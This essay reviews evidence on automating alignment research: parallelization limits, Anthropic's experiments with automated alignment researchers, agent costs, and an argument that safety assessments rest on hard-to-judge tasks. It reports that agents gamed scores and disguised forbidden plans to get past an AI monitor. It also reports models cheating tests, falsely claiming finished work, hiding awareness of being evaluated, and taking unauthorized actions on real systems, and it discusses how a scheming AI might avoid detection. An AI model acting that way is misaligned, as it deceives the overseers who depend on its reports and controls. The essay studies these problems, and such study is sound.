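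The comparison also leaves out the time a real company would spend waiting for training runs to finish. With 50 years available, AutomatedCorp could spend five of them on a single run with 50,000 chips. A real company with fast agents has only one year, so it would have to finish that run in a tenth of a year on 2.5 million chips, which may not be possible. Greenblatt tells readers to ignore this advantage of AutomatedCorp's, but one replied that he couldn't and that it had become the main driver of his intuition. The thought experiment supports the view that faster thinking is worth a great deal when experiments keep pace, but it doesn't address whether they can.

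### Whether parallel work has a ceiling

Because a power law has no upper limit, the formula implies that a company with enough agents could finish any project within an hour, even at λ = 0.4. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. He gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

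He therefore adds a second input to research, "parallelization technology", which covers whatever lets people or agents divide work, coordinate it and put the results together:

effective research input = the smaller of (raw research input, what parallelization technology can absorb)

One of his examples is Anthropic's agent teams, which let a project make good use of more compute at once. Another would be a simulator accurate enough to test many changes to the factory in parallel. But someone has to develop such tools first, and that research also includes steps that must be done in sequence.

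Trammell identifies two causes of the ceiling in AI research. First, experiments have "serial depth", meaning that some computations must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but shortening a single experiment takes faster chips or some other technical advance. Second, researchers have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. AI agents have an advantage over people in this because they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many agents can usefully work together, followed by a new limit.

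Progress after full automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology in general, progress accelerates later and less sharply. If it rises more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it indefinitely.

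In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy with fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors. Growth becomes explosive within six years, and they find that bottlenecks do not overturn this if automation spreads fast enough. According to Trammell, neither this model nor the other usual ones include parallelization technology yet. He says forecasts are incomplete without it, but does not claim that it will prevent explosive growth.

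Almost nobody has measured how much parallel work can speed up research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, for a fixed period and watching for the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. In his underlying paper, quoted in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, he also proposes studying past improvements to NanoGPT training. Researchers could have found these improvements all at once if they work independently, but probably had to find them in order if some help only in combination with others. The same method would suit alignment research, where data could replace some of the arguments based on the examples of Einstein and Grothendieck.

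The commentator who quotes the paper expects that agents with shared memory and direct access to one another's internal states will eventually overcome most of the coordination problem. Serial depth would then be the main limit.

### A floor of 40 days

A change to the example of the 1,000 projects shows how serial depth limits a safety window. Suppose the projects come in four rounds of 250. Each round studies a newly trained model, and the group needs the results of one round before it can train the model for the next. Each training run takes 10 working days. The specifications are ready, agents take a total of one day to execute all 1,000 projects, and the 50 staff review each round in 5 days. The company has enough chips for all the work.

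| Arrangement | Training | Execution | Review that adds to the total | Total working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training runs needed | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Four runs, with review during the next run | 40 | 1 | 5 | 46 |
| As above, with twice as many agents | 40 | 0.5 | 5 | 45.5 |
| Four runs, each waiting for review of the last round | 40 | 1 | 20 | 61 |

The four runs take at least 40 days, however many agents work on the project. The order of the work matters more than the number of agents. If staff let the next run start before reviewing the previous round, they save 15 days but may train a model on a mistaken result. If they can do without one run, the minimum falls to 30 days.

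Agents might also discover a better training method, which could shorten this minimum time. If it halved the computation that each run needs, the same chips would finish the four runs in 20 days. In Forethought's model of accelerating AI research, developers similarly use some of their efficiency gains to halve training time whenever progress becomes twice as fast, so the need to retrain hardly changes the forecast. A safety team that needs to test the frontier model itself has less freedom to shorten training, because it has to wait for runs of whatever size the frontier requires.

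With a floor like this, extra time produces results in steps. In 36 working days, the group can train three models and review 750 projects. Adding a few days or doubling the number of agents doesn't finish any more projects, but ten more days are enough to train the fourth model and review the last 250 projects.

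## What automated alignment researchers have achieved, and at what cost

In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments with automated alignment researchers. Both used problems with short training runs and an automatic score, so the agents could test many ideas within a few days. These experiments are the most direct evidence so far of what AI labor can add to safety research in a given amount of calendar time.

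### Weak-to-strong supervision

The first experiment concerns weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A good method gets the strong model to use its full capability without picking up its teacher's mistakes.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a task in which a model has to pick the better of two chat responses. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

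PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong student model reaches when it trains on the correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling. If the teacher picks the better response 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a method that gets the student to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

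Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. Every agent had its own workspace, access to a shared forum and code store, and a remote server that scored its predictions. The agents chose their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and read one another's findings. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. In the example above, the student would reach 79.4% with that method, compared with 64.6% with the human-tuned one.

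The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 overstates the agents' advantage. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of what the agents did. The people also only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents took five days instead of seven, so the main gain was a much better result in about the same time.

### How well the methods transferred

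The agents could submit predictions without limit, so they were in effect optimizing for the test. Wen and colleagues therefore tried the two strongest methods on new kinds of data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter still double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. This method relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are much less accurate for code.

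The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls the method tested the agents' most effective, but the research post describes one with a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, well below the best. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* made this failure its headline. The failure is weak evidence against automated research, because the team tried only one method and one simple way of reading the model's preferences. It does show that a high score on two small models doesn't establish progress on a frontier model, which takes further time to test.

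### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment, by Chen and colleagues in August 2026, covered ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, wrote a short paper describing a training method and submitted its code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score.

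To score a method, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it had closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. A method therefore scored zero if even one benchmark did not improve. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they did not allow agents to copy behavior from a stronger model.

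Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held in simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke the misbehavior. This is better evidence of transfer than the first experiment's, probably because the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. When a team optimized for a single test of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in data), it closed 71% of the gap on that test but almost none of the gap on two others.

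Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 tested methods. On deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and people 20%. The 20% is an average over six human proposals, and Claude's best method beat the best of them by a much smaller margin. Chen and colleagues treat the results as evidence that people could choose the benchmarks, let agents search for methods and then refine what the agents find, rather than as a direct comparison between agents and people.

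Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best set closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is close to the direct alignment work that a developer would want done in a safety window. However, the result covers only the ten failures that the agent was trying to reduce, and nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

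### Gaming the score

In both experiments, some agents tried to raise the score without solving the problem. In the first, agents found shortcuts that bypassed the weak teacher, kept whichever random variation scored best, and worked out hidden answers from changes in their scores. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tests hard to game, but they did not predict these tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of research. The team disqualified the entries it caught.

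Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts. They excluded the 39 (2.4%) in which it confirmed cheating. In two thirds of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

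The 2.4% counts only what the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) introduces a test of whether research agents can locate this kind of gaming in a project, and current agents are not good enough at this. Until they are, people have to inspect at least the most promising results, which takes staff time in every month of a window. This has been manageable so far. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to devise the methods themselves.

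### Why different starting points helped

In the first experiment, the researchers gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine started without directions. Its agents soon converged on a few approaches, mainly training the student on its own predictions, and progressed more slowly. They ended at almost three times the human baseline, well short of 0.97.

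A simple model explains why this matters. If each attempt's score follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and any two attempts have correlation *r*, then

expected best of *N* attempts = μ + σ × √(1 − *r*) × *a*

where *a* depends only on *N* and is about 1.5 for nine attempts. With independent attempts, *r* is 0 and the best of nine is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.9, it is less than half a standard deviation above, which is worse than the best of two independent attempts. Copies of one model already tend to have similar ideas, and a shared forum can make their work even more alike, since everyone copies the current leader.

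In smaller tests by Wen and colleagues, more detailed guidance hurt the agents' performance. Agents made to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse because they could no longer run a small experiment before committing to a large one. Agents also did worse with a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

Chen and colleagues got a different result when they assigned ideas from human researchers. They compared teams whose five agents each started from a different idea, teams that shared one idea and teams that had none. They ran seven teams of each type, compared with one per setting in the study by Wen and colleagues, and found no benefit from either kind of guidance. The teams with five ideas began with more variety but lost it within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run all the teams were using little more than one family of methods. The two results are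 compatible if different starting points help only while agents keep to them. Chen and colleagues let agents abandon their assigned idea after a fair try, and a shared leaderboard showed everyone which method was winning.

Work on other scored problems also suggests that agents need to stay on different tasks throughout. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents writing code for AI chips produced faster code when they had specialized roles and shared findings than when they only shared findings or worked alone. According to *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), parallel agents without assigned work repeatedly built the same feature.

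### What an agent-hour costs

The first experiment cost about $18,000 for 800 agent-hours, or $22 per agent-hour, including computation for the experiments. Chen and colleagues give a figure of about $4, but it covers only running the agent. They paid their human researchers $150 an hour.

The cost of experiments probably explains most of the difference between $4 and $22. In *Athanor* (2026), a system for research on further training of existing models, agents worked on a project for 104 hours at a total cost of about $11,800, or $28 per agent-hour. Running the agents made up 9% of that. Larger models increase this imbalance. Chen and colleagues also ran two week-long projects on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, using twelve agents with eight GPUs each. At the GPU price in *Athanor*, each project would cost about $56,000 for GPUs and, at $4 per agent-hour, $8,000 for agents.

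These are low prices for a leading AI company. If money were the only constraint, the company could run thousands of such agents during a safety window.

### Whether thousands of agents could turn months into hours

Wen and colleagues' experiment does not test their claim that, in principle, thousands of parallel agents could "compress months of human research into hours". Their graphs plot the score against cumulative hours, added up over nine agents. A total of 800 hours is about 89 hours for each of the nine, but 800 agents working for one hour each would reach the same total. Each training run took up to two hours, so many of those 800 agents would not finish one. An agent with 89 hours can complete more than forty such runs in a row and use the results of each to design the next.

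The experiment by Chen and colleagues leaves the same question unanswered. Five agents tested about 150 methods per failure, or about 30 each. With 150 agents, each could have tested one method and the search would have taken an hour or two, but no agent could have learned from another's results. In a single trial on sycophancy, agents closed 23% of the gap when they could see one another's findings and 17% when they could not. This result is only suggestive, because repeated runs varied by more than those 6 percentage points.

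#### Experiments that varied the number of agents

The best data on using more agents to save time come from Meta. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran one to eight agents, each with its own GPU, on 30 past machine-learning competitions. The table shows the agents' average percentile among the human competitors.

| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
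|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, without building on earlier results | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Eight agents did slightly better in 3 hours than one agent did in 24, using the same number of agent-hours. This speedup depended on the agents building on earlier solutions, since eight agents that started from scratch each time ended up barely ahead of a single agent. After the first few hours, eight agents did no better than four.

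Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

percentile = 100 × *g*/(*g* + 1), with *g* = 0.973 × log(2.631*t* + 1) × log(4.854*N* + 1)

Here *t* is the time in hours, *N* is the number of agents and the logarithms are to base 10. The formula implies that about 1,400 agents could match in 3 hours what eight agents achieve in 72, using 4,300 agent-hours instead of 576. Matching it in one hour would take about 670,000 agents. Both estimates extend the formula far beyond the eight agents it describes, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that thousands of agents might cut the time from days to hours by using several times as many agent-hours, and that each further reduction would require many more.

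In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 100 agents in November. Their study comes close to the test that Trammell proposed, in which growing groups of agents get the same problem. It covers 12 scored tasks, including chip code, formal proofs and machine learning, and every agent had 12 hours. Fifty agents working independently achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 did. A single team of 100 with a shared forum did worse than a team of 64 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

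The best arrangement was usually ten separate teams of ten agents. Agents within a team learned from one another, and separating the teams kept their approaches different. On average, the best of these ten teams scored 27% higher than the best of 100 independent agents. On one formal proof task, the best team scored 55 out of 100, compared with 19 for the best independent agent.

That is still far short of thousands. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 independent attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Extra copies add even less when a model performs consistently, and Wang and colleagues found that a stronger model's scores varied little from run to run.

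Other studies are more encouraging about speed. *AutoScientists* (2026) projects that nine agents would work about 3.25 times as fast as two, if all of them could run at once. That implies a λ of roughly 0.78 in the power law for the parallelization penalty, which is a milder penalty than the 0.4 to 0.6 that forecasters often assume. In *ENPIRE* (2026), where each agent controlled a robot, adding agents greatly shortened the time needed to find a reliable way to do a physical task. But these studies also involve small groups.

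#### Why extra hours also bring less

If extra hours stop helping, a developer loses little by replacing them with extra agents. In one task studied by Wang and colleagues, an agent's average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7 between its sixth and twelfth hour, and two agents working together for six hours did better than one agent working for twelve. Progress also slowed in the week-long projects by Chen and colleagues. The table shows the projects' best scores, on a scale where 100 would mean closing the whole gap on all ten failures.

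| Time since the start | 32-billion-parameter model | 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| 7 days | 21.6 | 38.7 |

On the larger model, twelve agents made 112 more submissions over the last 80 hours without improvement. The evaluator rejected some higher-scoring methods, most of which made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

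Some of this slowdown may come from how the agents work rather than from the problem. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents make smaller changes and reason less as their record of past attempts grows. On one programming problem, a team of four agents that had stopped improving gained only 1.4% from 30 more proposals per agent. When the researchers erased everything except the best solution and restarted the agents, the team gained 9.2% at a lower cost. Chen and colleagues already gave agents a fresh session for each method, but the agents kept notes and a leaderboard of earlier attempts. A developer that manages its agents' memory better might therefore get more out of a long window than these curves suggest.

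#### Waiting for experiments

Faster agents would not have shortened these projects much. In *Athanor*, agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs to run and only 9% working. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week project in which about 90% of the time went to training and queues. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), the share of time spent on training and grading ranged from 35% to 95%. If thinking takes up 10% of a project's time, Amdahl's law implies that an agent that thinks 30 times as fast would finish the project only about 1.1 times as fast.

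More chips would eliminate the queues and shorten some of the runs, but they wouldn't necessarily improve the research. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that the average score of an agent's papers fell slightly after it was moved to much more powerful GPUs.

#### What a proper test would need

To test the claim, researchers could give the same problem to teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with enough chips that no agent has to wait, and record how long each team takes to reach a fixed score. The agents should not be able to submit predictions on the data used for scoring, and each team size should be tested several times because luck affects the results so much. The claim would gain support if the time kept falling almost in proportion as agents were added. If the time stopped falling at, say, ten hours, that would be an estimate of how long the problem's longest chain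 of dependent steps takes. At $22 per agent-hour, running a thousand agents for ten hours would cost $220,000, which a large AI company could easily afford.

A test would also need a better human baseline. The claim is about months of human research, but the people in the first experiment had a week, and those in the second worked for a day without running any experiments. No one seems to have independently replicated either study yet, although the code for both is public.

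### Which research these studies cover

Both experiments cover empirical research and direct alignment work on crisp tasks, which have a clear criterion for success. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision because the problem is unusually easy to automate, and that the result does not make Claude a general-purpose alignment scientist. Leike, a co-author of the first study, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that many other areas are measurable too. For instance, automated audits can measure the alignment of production models, and automated attacks can test the safeguards around an AI that may be misaligned. He thinks researchers could make further areas measurable by writing a scoring guide and refining it until it is hard to game.

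Neither experiment includes conceptual research or any other fuzzy task, where experts may disagree about what counts as success. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives reason to doubt that the results would carry over to such tasks. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often gave extremely misleading accounts of their work on very hard tasks. Opus 4.6 is the model that reached 0.97 when a server checked every result. Deciding what to measure also remains largely human work. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that people still play a pivotal role in coming up with ideas for new benchmarks.

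Chen and colleagues also point out that some alignment failures are so new or rare that no benchmark exists for them, which leaves agents with nothing to optimize. They add that other failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, so each test of a possible fix also takes days. They worry that alignment research would then advance more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. If each test takes three days, only ten can be run in sequence in a month, compared with more than a thousand half-hour training runs.

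## Research results that no score can check

In both of Anthropic's experiments, agents learned within hours whether a method had worked, because a server returned a score. Much of alignment research has no such score, so someone has to judge what a result means, and adding agents or chips does not make that judgment more reliable.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and a harder kind

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea they take from Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have a clear criterion of success, while fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a research paper implies, do not.

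Nobody can write down an exact rule for recognizing a bus in a photograph, but people recognize buses very well, so developers can train an AI on their answers despite the task's fuzziness. Training is harder on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is also systematically flawed, meaning that people tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of a hundred reviewers is almost always right if each errs independently a fifth of the time, but it is no better than one reviewer's judgment if they all have the same misconception.

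Scientists have often shared the same misconception. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium in which light waves were supposed to travel, without good evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity.

Alignment research has many tasks whose results no score can check because researchers cannot directly measure whether a model is aligned. A capabilities researcher trains a model, runs a benchmark and adjusts the training. The equivalent test in alignment would be to put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and see whether it does. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They must judge how much each proxy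 reveals about the model's alignment.

Research work that looks easy to score also requires judgment. An agent that attacks a model to find its failures must choose which behaviors to look for, how to build the scenario, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and what to report. Those choices affect whether the experiment is valid, so a developer can't give agents the work that looks easy to score and keep all the judgment calls for people.

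### What an honesty test implies about a stronger model

Suppose developers ask an AI 1,000 questions that tempt it to lie, and it never does. If the questions are a random sample of their kind, the developers can be 95% confident that the AI lies on fewer than 0.3% of such questions. With a million questions and no lies, the limit would fall to 0.0003%. More compute can therefore make the estimate very precise, but neither figure applies to a different kind of question or to the more capable model the developers want to release next.

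To extend the result to that model, someone has to judge whether the AI behaved honestly because it is honest or because it realized it was being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal activity into plain text. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, which reviewers would have missed if they had read only its answers.

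Reading what a model writes is also becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A clean transcript from a newer model may therefore be weaker evidence than the same transcript from an older one.

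Experts disagree even about the models they already use. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones. Five months later, Redwood Research published the view that current models are pretty misaligned because they often oversell their work. They disagree partly about what to measure. Redwood is describing everyday behavior, while evhub also considers what a model would want on ideal reflection. By that measure, he finds it hard to choose between Claude 3 Opus and a typical person.

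### The overall safety assessment

A developer has to use all such evidence to decide whether to release a new system. Bowkis and colleagues call the basis for this decision an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming, given everything the researchers have found. The assessment could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgment. It must show low risk and be calibrated, meaning that about 1% of all systems given a 1% risk of scheming really are scheming.

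Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which people first confirm that an initial agent is not scheming. That agent helps them study and assess its successor, the successor helps assess the next one, and so on up to superintelligence. The hope is that each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, so its predecessor can do the research needed to align it. Each assessment also has to cover the new agent's future research. People must expect to be able to judge that research well enough to produce a sound assessment of the next agent.

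### The argument of Bowkis and colleagues

The argument runs as follows:

1. An automated alignment program has to produce an overall safety assessment that is calibrated and shows low risk.
2. Producing one involves hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Researchers must judge what proxies imply about real alignment, and they must combine results whose uncertainties are correlated.
3. Because human judgment on these tasks is systematically flawed, the research will contain errors that nobody detects. This is true whether people do the work or agents trained on people's feedback do it.
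4. Errors in AI research will probably be harder to detect than errors in human research.
5. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. In alignment, a company that trusts a wrong assessment may deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake.
6. Agents therefore have to perform these tasks reliably the first time, and nobody yet has a proven way to train them to do so.

If this is right, a company could release a dangerous system believing it was safe, even if none of its AI researchers had sabotaged anything. Bowkis and colleagues deliberately leave out sabotage. They also leave out the case in which people and agents find no way to align the next system, because the company would then at least know it had failed.

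The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third shows that errors are likely, but not that they are large enough to change a decision. If the true risk is one in a million and the assessment is wrong by a factor of ten, the company would probably release the system either way.

The fifth premise is too strong as a claim about all of alignment, because companies learn from failures they survive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online. Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It announced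 changes to its practices about a month after reporting the first incidents.

However, Anthropic had already described both alignment problems in documents published with earlier models, and knowing about them did not prevent the incidents. Scheming is also the failure least likely to give this kind of warning, because an AI with a hidden objective has a reason to avoid small incidents that would lead people to retrain it. The premise therefore holds for the risk that the overall safety assessment is supposed to estimate, even though it fails for many other alignment problems.

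Where feedback exists, it takes calendar time, because people have to use the system, notice a problem, find its cause and change the training. If each round of this takes a month or two, a developer with a six-month window gets only a few rounds.

### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect reviewers to miss more errors in AI research than in human research, though some of these reasons are better supported than others.

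#### Optimization pressure

Developers train agents on human approval, so the errors that survive are the ones people don't notice. If an agent makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, they find 50 of the 100. Training then eliminates errors of the kinds they found, which leaves 5 obvious and 45 subtle ones. At the next review they find only 9. Detected errors have fallen by 82%, but actual errors have fallen by only half.

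Human researchers also write for reviewers, but few receive nearly as many corrections as an AI does in training. There is good evidence that current models try to look successful. Bowkis and colleagues note that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. They also cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. But developers caught these failures, so the figures don't measure how many errors escape review. This reason is still probably the strongest of the five, because it follows from how developers train the agents.

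#### Alien mistakes

Agents can make mistakes that a human researcher would not, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking the test. Models can also recognize a text's author from subtle clues, so an agent's writing style could give away a test.

Adding an automatic check for a mistake like the revealing file name is easy once someone has noticed it, but noticing it is harder. In Anthropic's first experiment, agents kept finding tricks that their human supervisors had not predicted. However, if people and AI systems working together make different kinds of mistakes, each can catch some of the other's errors.

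#### Correlated research

Copies of one model share weights, training data and any bias in the system that scored them during training. In Anthropic's first experiment, the agents that started without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches. This is evidence that they have similar ideas, not that they make similar errors, but agents that all think of the same method may well overlook the same flaw.

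Human scientists share teachers, journals and fashions, so their mistakes overlap too, though less than those of copies of one AI model. A developer can reduce the overlap in its AI researchers' mistakes by using models from several companies, although those models were trained on much the same papers. It can also measure the overlap more easily than in people, by giving many copies the same question and counting how often they make the same mistake, but this works only for questions with known answers.

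#### Research volume

Agents produce more research than people do, which pressures reviewers to work quickly and makes hidden connections between papers harder to find. Ten papers form 45 pairs that might share an assumption, and 1,000 papers form 499,500. Even checking every pair can miss dependencies that appear only when three or more papers are considered together.

Developers have more control over this problem than over the other four, since they can choose to produce less. They could also have an agent select the most important papers, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgment of what is important.

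#### Arguments that people cannot evaluate

The case for trusting a superintelligence may rest on concepts people cannot follow, which would prevent them from finding any errors in it. A computer can check a formal proof that nobody understands, but someone still has to decide whether the theorem describes the real AI system.

This matters least at the start of a window, when Bowkis and colleagues expect people to still set the targets and assemble the evidence themselves. Later, agents will propose their own research methods and measures of alignment, and a flaw in one of those measures would affect every study that used it.

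Bowkis and colleagues conclude that undetected errors are likely to be a worse problem in AI research than in human research. They support this with arguments and examples, but they don't count the errors that remain in either kind of research after review.

### Ten papers with the same assumption

People can also make errors when they combine results that are each correct within their limits. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, the risk is much higher than it appears.

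Suppose people initially think an agent is as likely to be scheming as not. They then read ten papers, each reporting a favorable test result that occurs 80% of the time if the agent is not scheming and 40% of the time if it is. Each result doubles the odds that the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they multiply those odds by 2^10, or 1,024, and the estimated probability of scheming falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

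Now suppose that all ten tests assume that the agent cannot tell a test from real use. There is a 10% chance that this is false, and if it is, all ten results will be favorable whether or not the agent is scheming. The probability of ten favorable results is then

if not scheming: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8^10 ≈ 0.197

if scheming: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4^10 ≈ 0.100

Since people began with even odds, the risk is 0.100/(0.100 + 0.197), or about 34%. That is roughly 350 times the risk someone would calculate by treating the papers as independent, even though each paper alone is almost as informative as before.

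The table shows what happens with other numbers of papers when all of them are favorable. The last column is for a milder failure, in which a false shared assumption makes each test come out favorable 80% of the time for any agent. The tests are then useless, but they don't all give the same result.

| Favorable papers | Risk if independent | Risk if a false assumption makes every result favorable | Risk if a false assumption makes the tests useless |
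|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 36% | 35% |
| 4 | 6% | 21% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 34% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 48% | 9.1% |

In the third column, the risk starts to rise again after four papers. Sound tests would pass a safe agent ten times in a row only about 11% of the time, so an unbroken run of good results is a sign that something is wrong with the tests. After ten favorable papers, the chance that the shared assumption is false has risen from 10% to 67%. Eight favorable results and two unfavorable ones would be much more reassuring, because they would rule out this kind of failure and leave a risk of about 3%.

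The rise in risk depends on the stipulation that a false assumption makes every result favorable. With the milder failure, more papers never increase the risk, but they can't reduce it below about 9%. In both cases, more compute produces more papers without a proportional increase in confidence.

The choice of which papers to produce with the compute matters much more. An eleventh favorable paper that relied on the same assumption would raise the risk from 34% to 36%. An equally strong paper that did not rely on it would lower the risk from 34% to 20%. If researchers had reduced the chance that the assumption was false from 10% to 1%, the risk after the original ten papers would be 8%.

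A developer can act on this only if someone has identified the assumption, and that is a fuzzy task too. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These help with the dependencies people have thought of, but new ones can appear suddenly. If the next agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at the same time.

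### Training on easier tasks

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents for work that people cannot judge reliably. One is generalization, in which developers train an agent on related tasks that are easier to check and rely on the skill to carry over. For example, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will then be good at designing experiments that reveal whether a model is honest.

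Bowkis and colleagues object that such training is only as good as the existing tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict something else. And if people can't judge the agent's experiments, they can't find out whether the skill carried over. They also doubt that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will solve the problem. Models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but people can judge writing well enough to give useful feedback.

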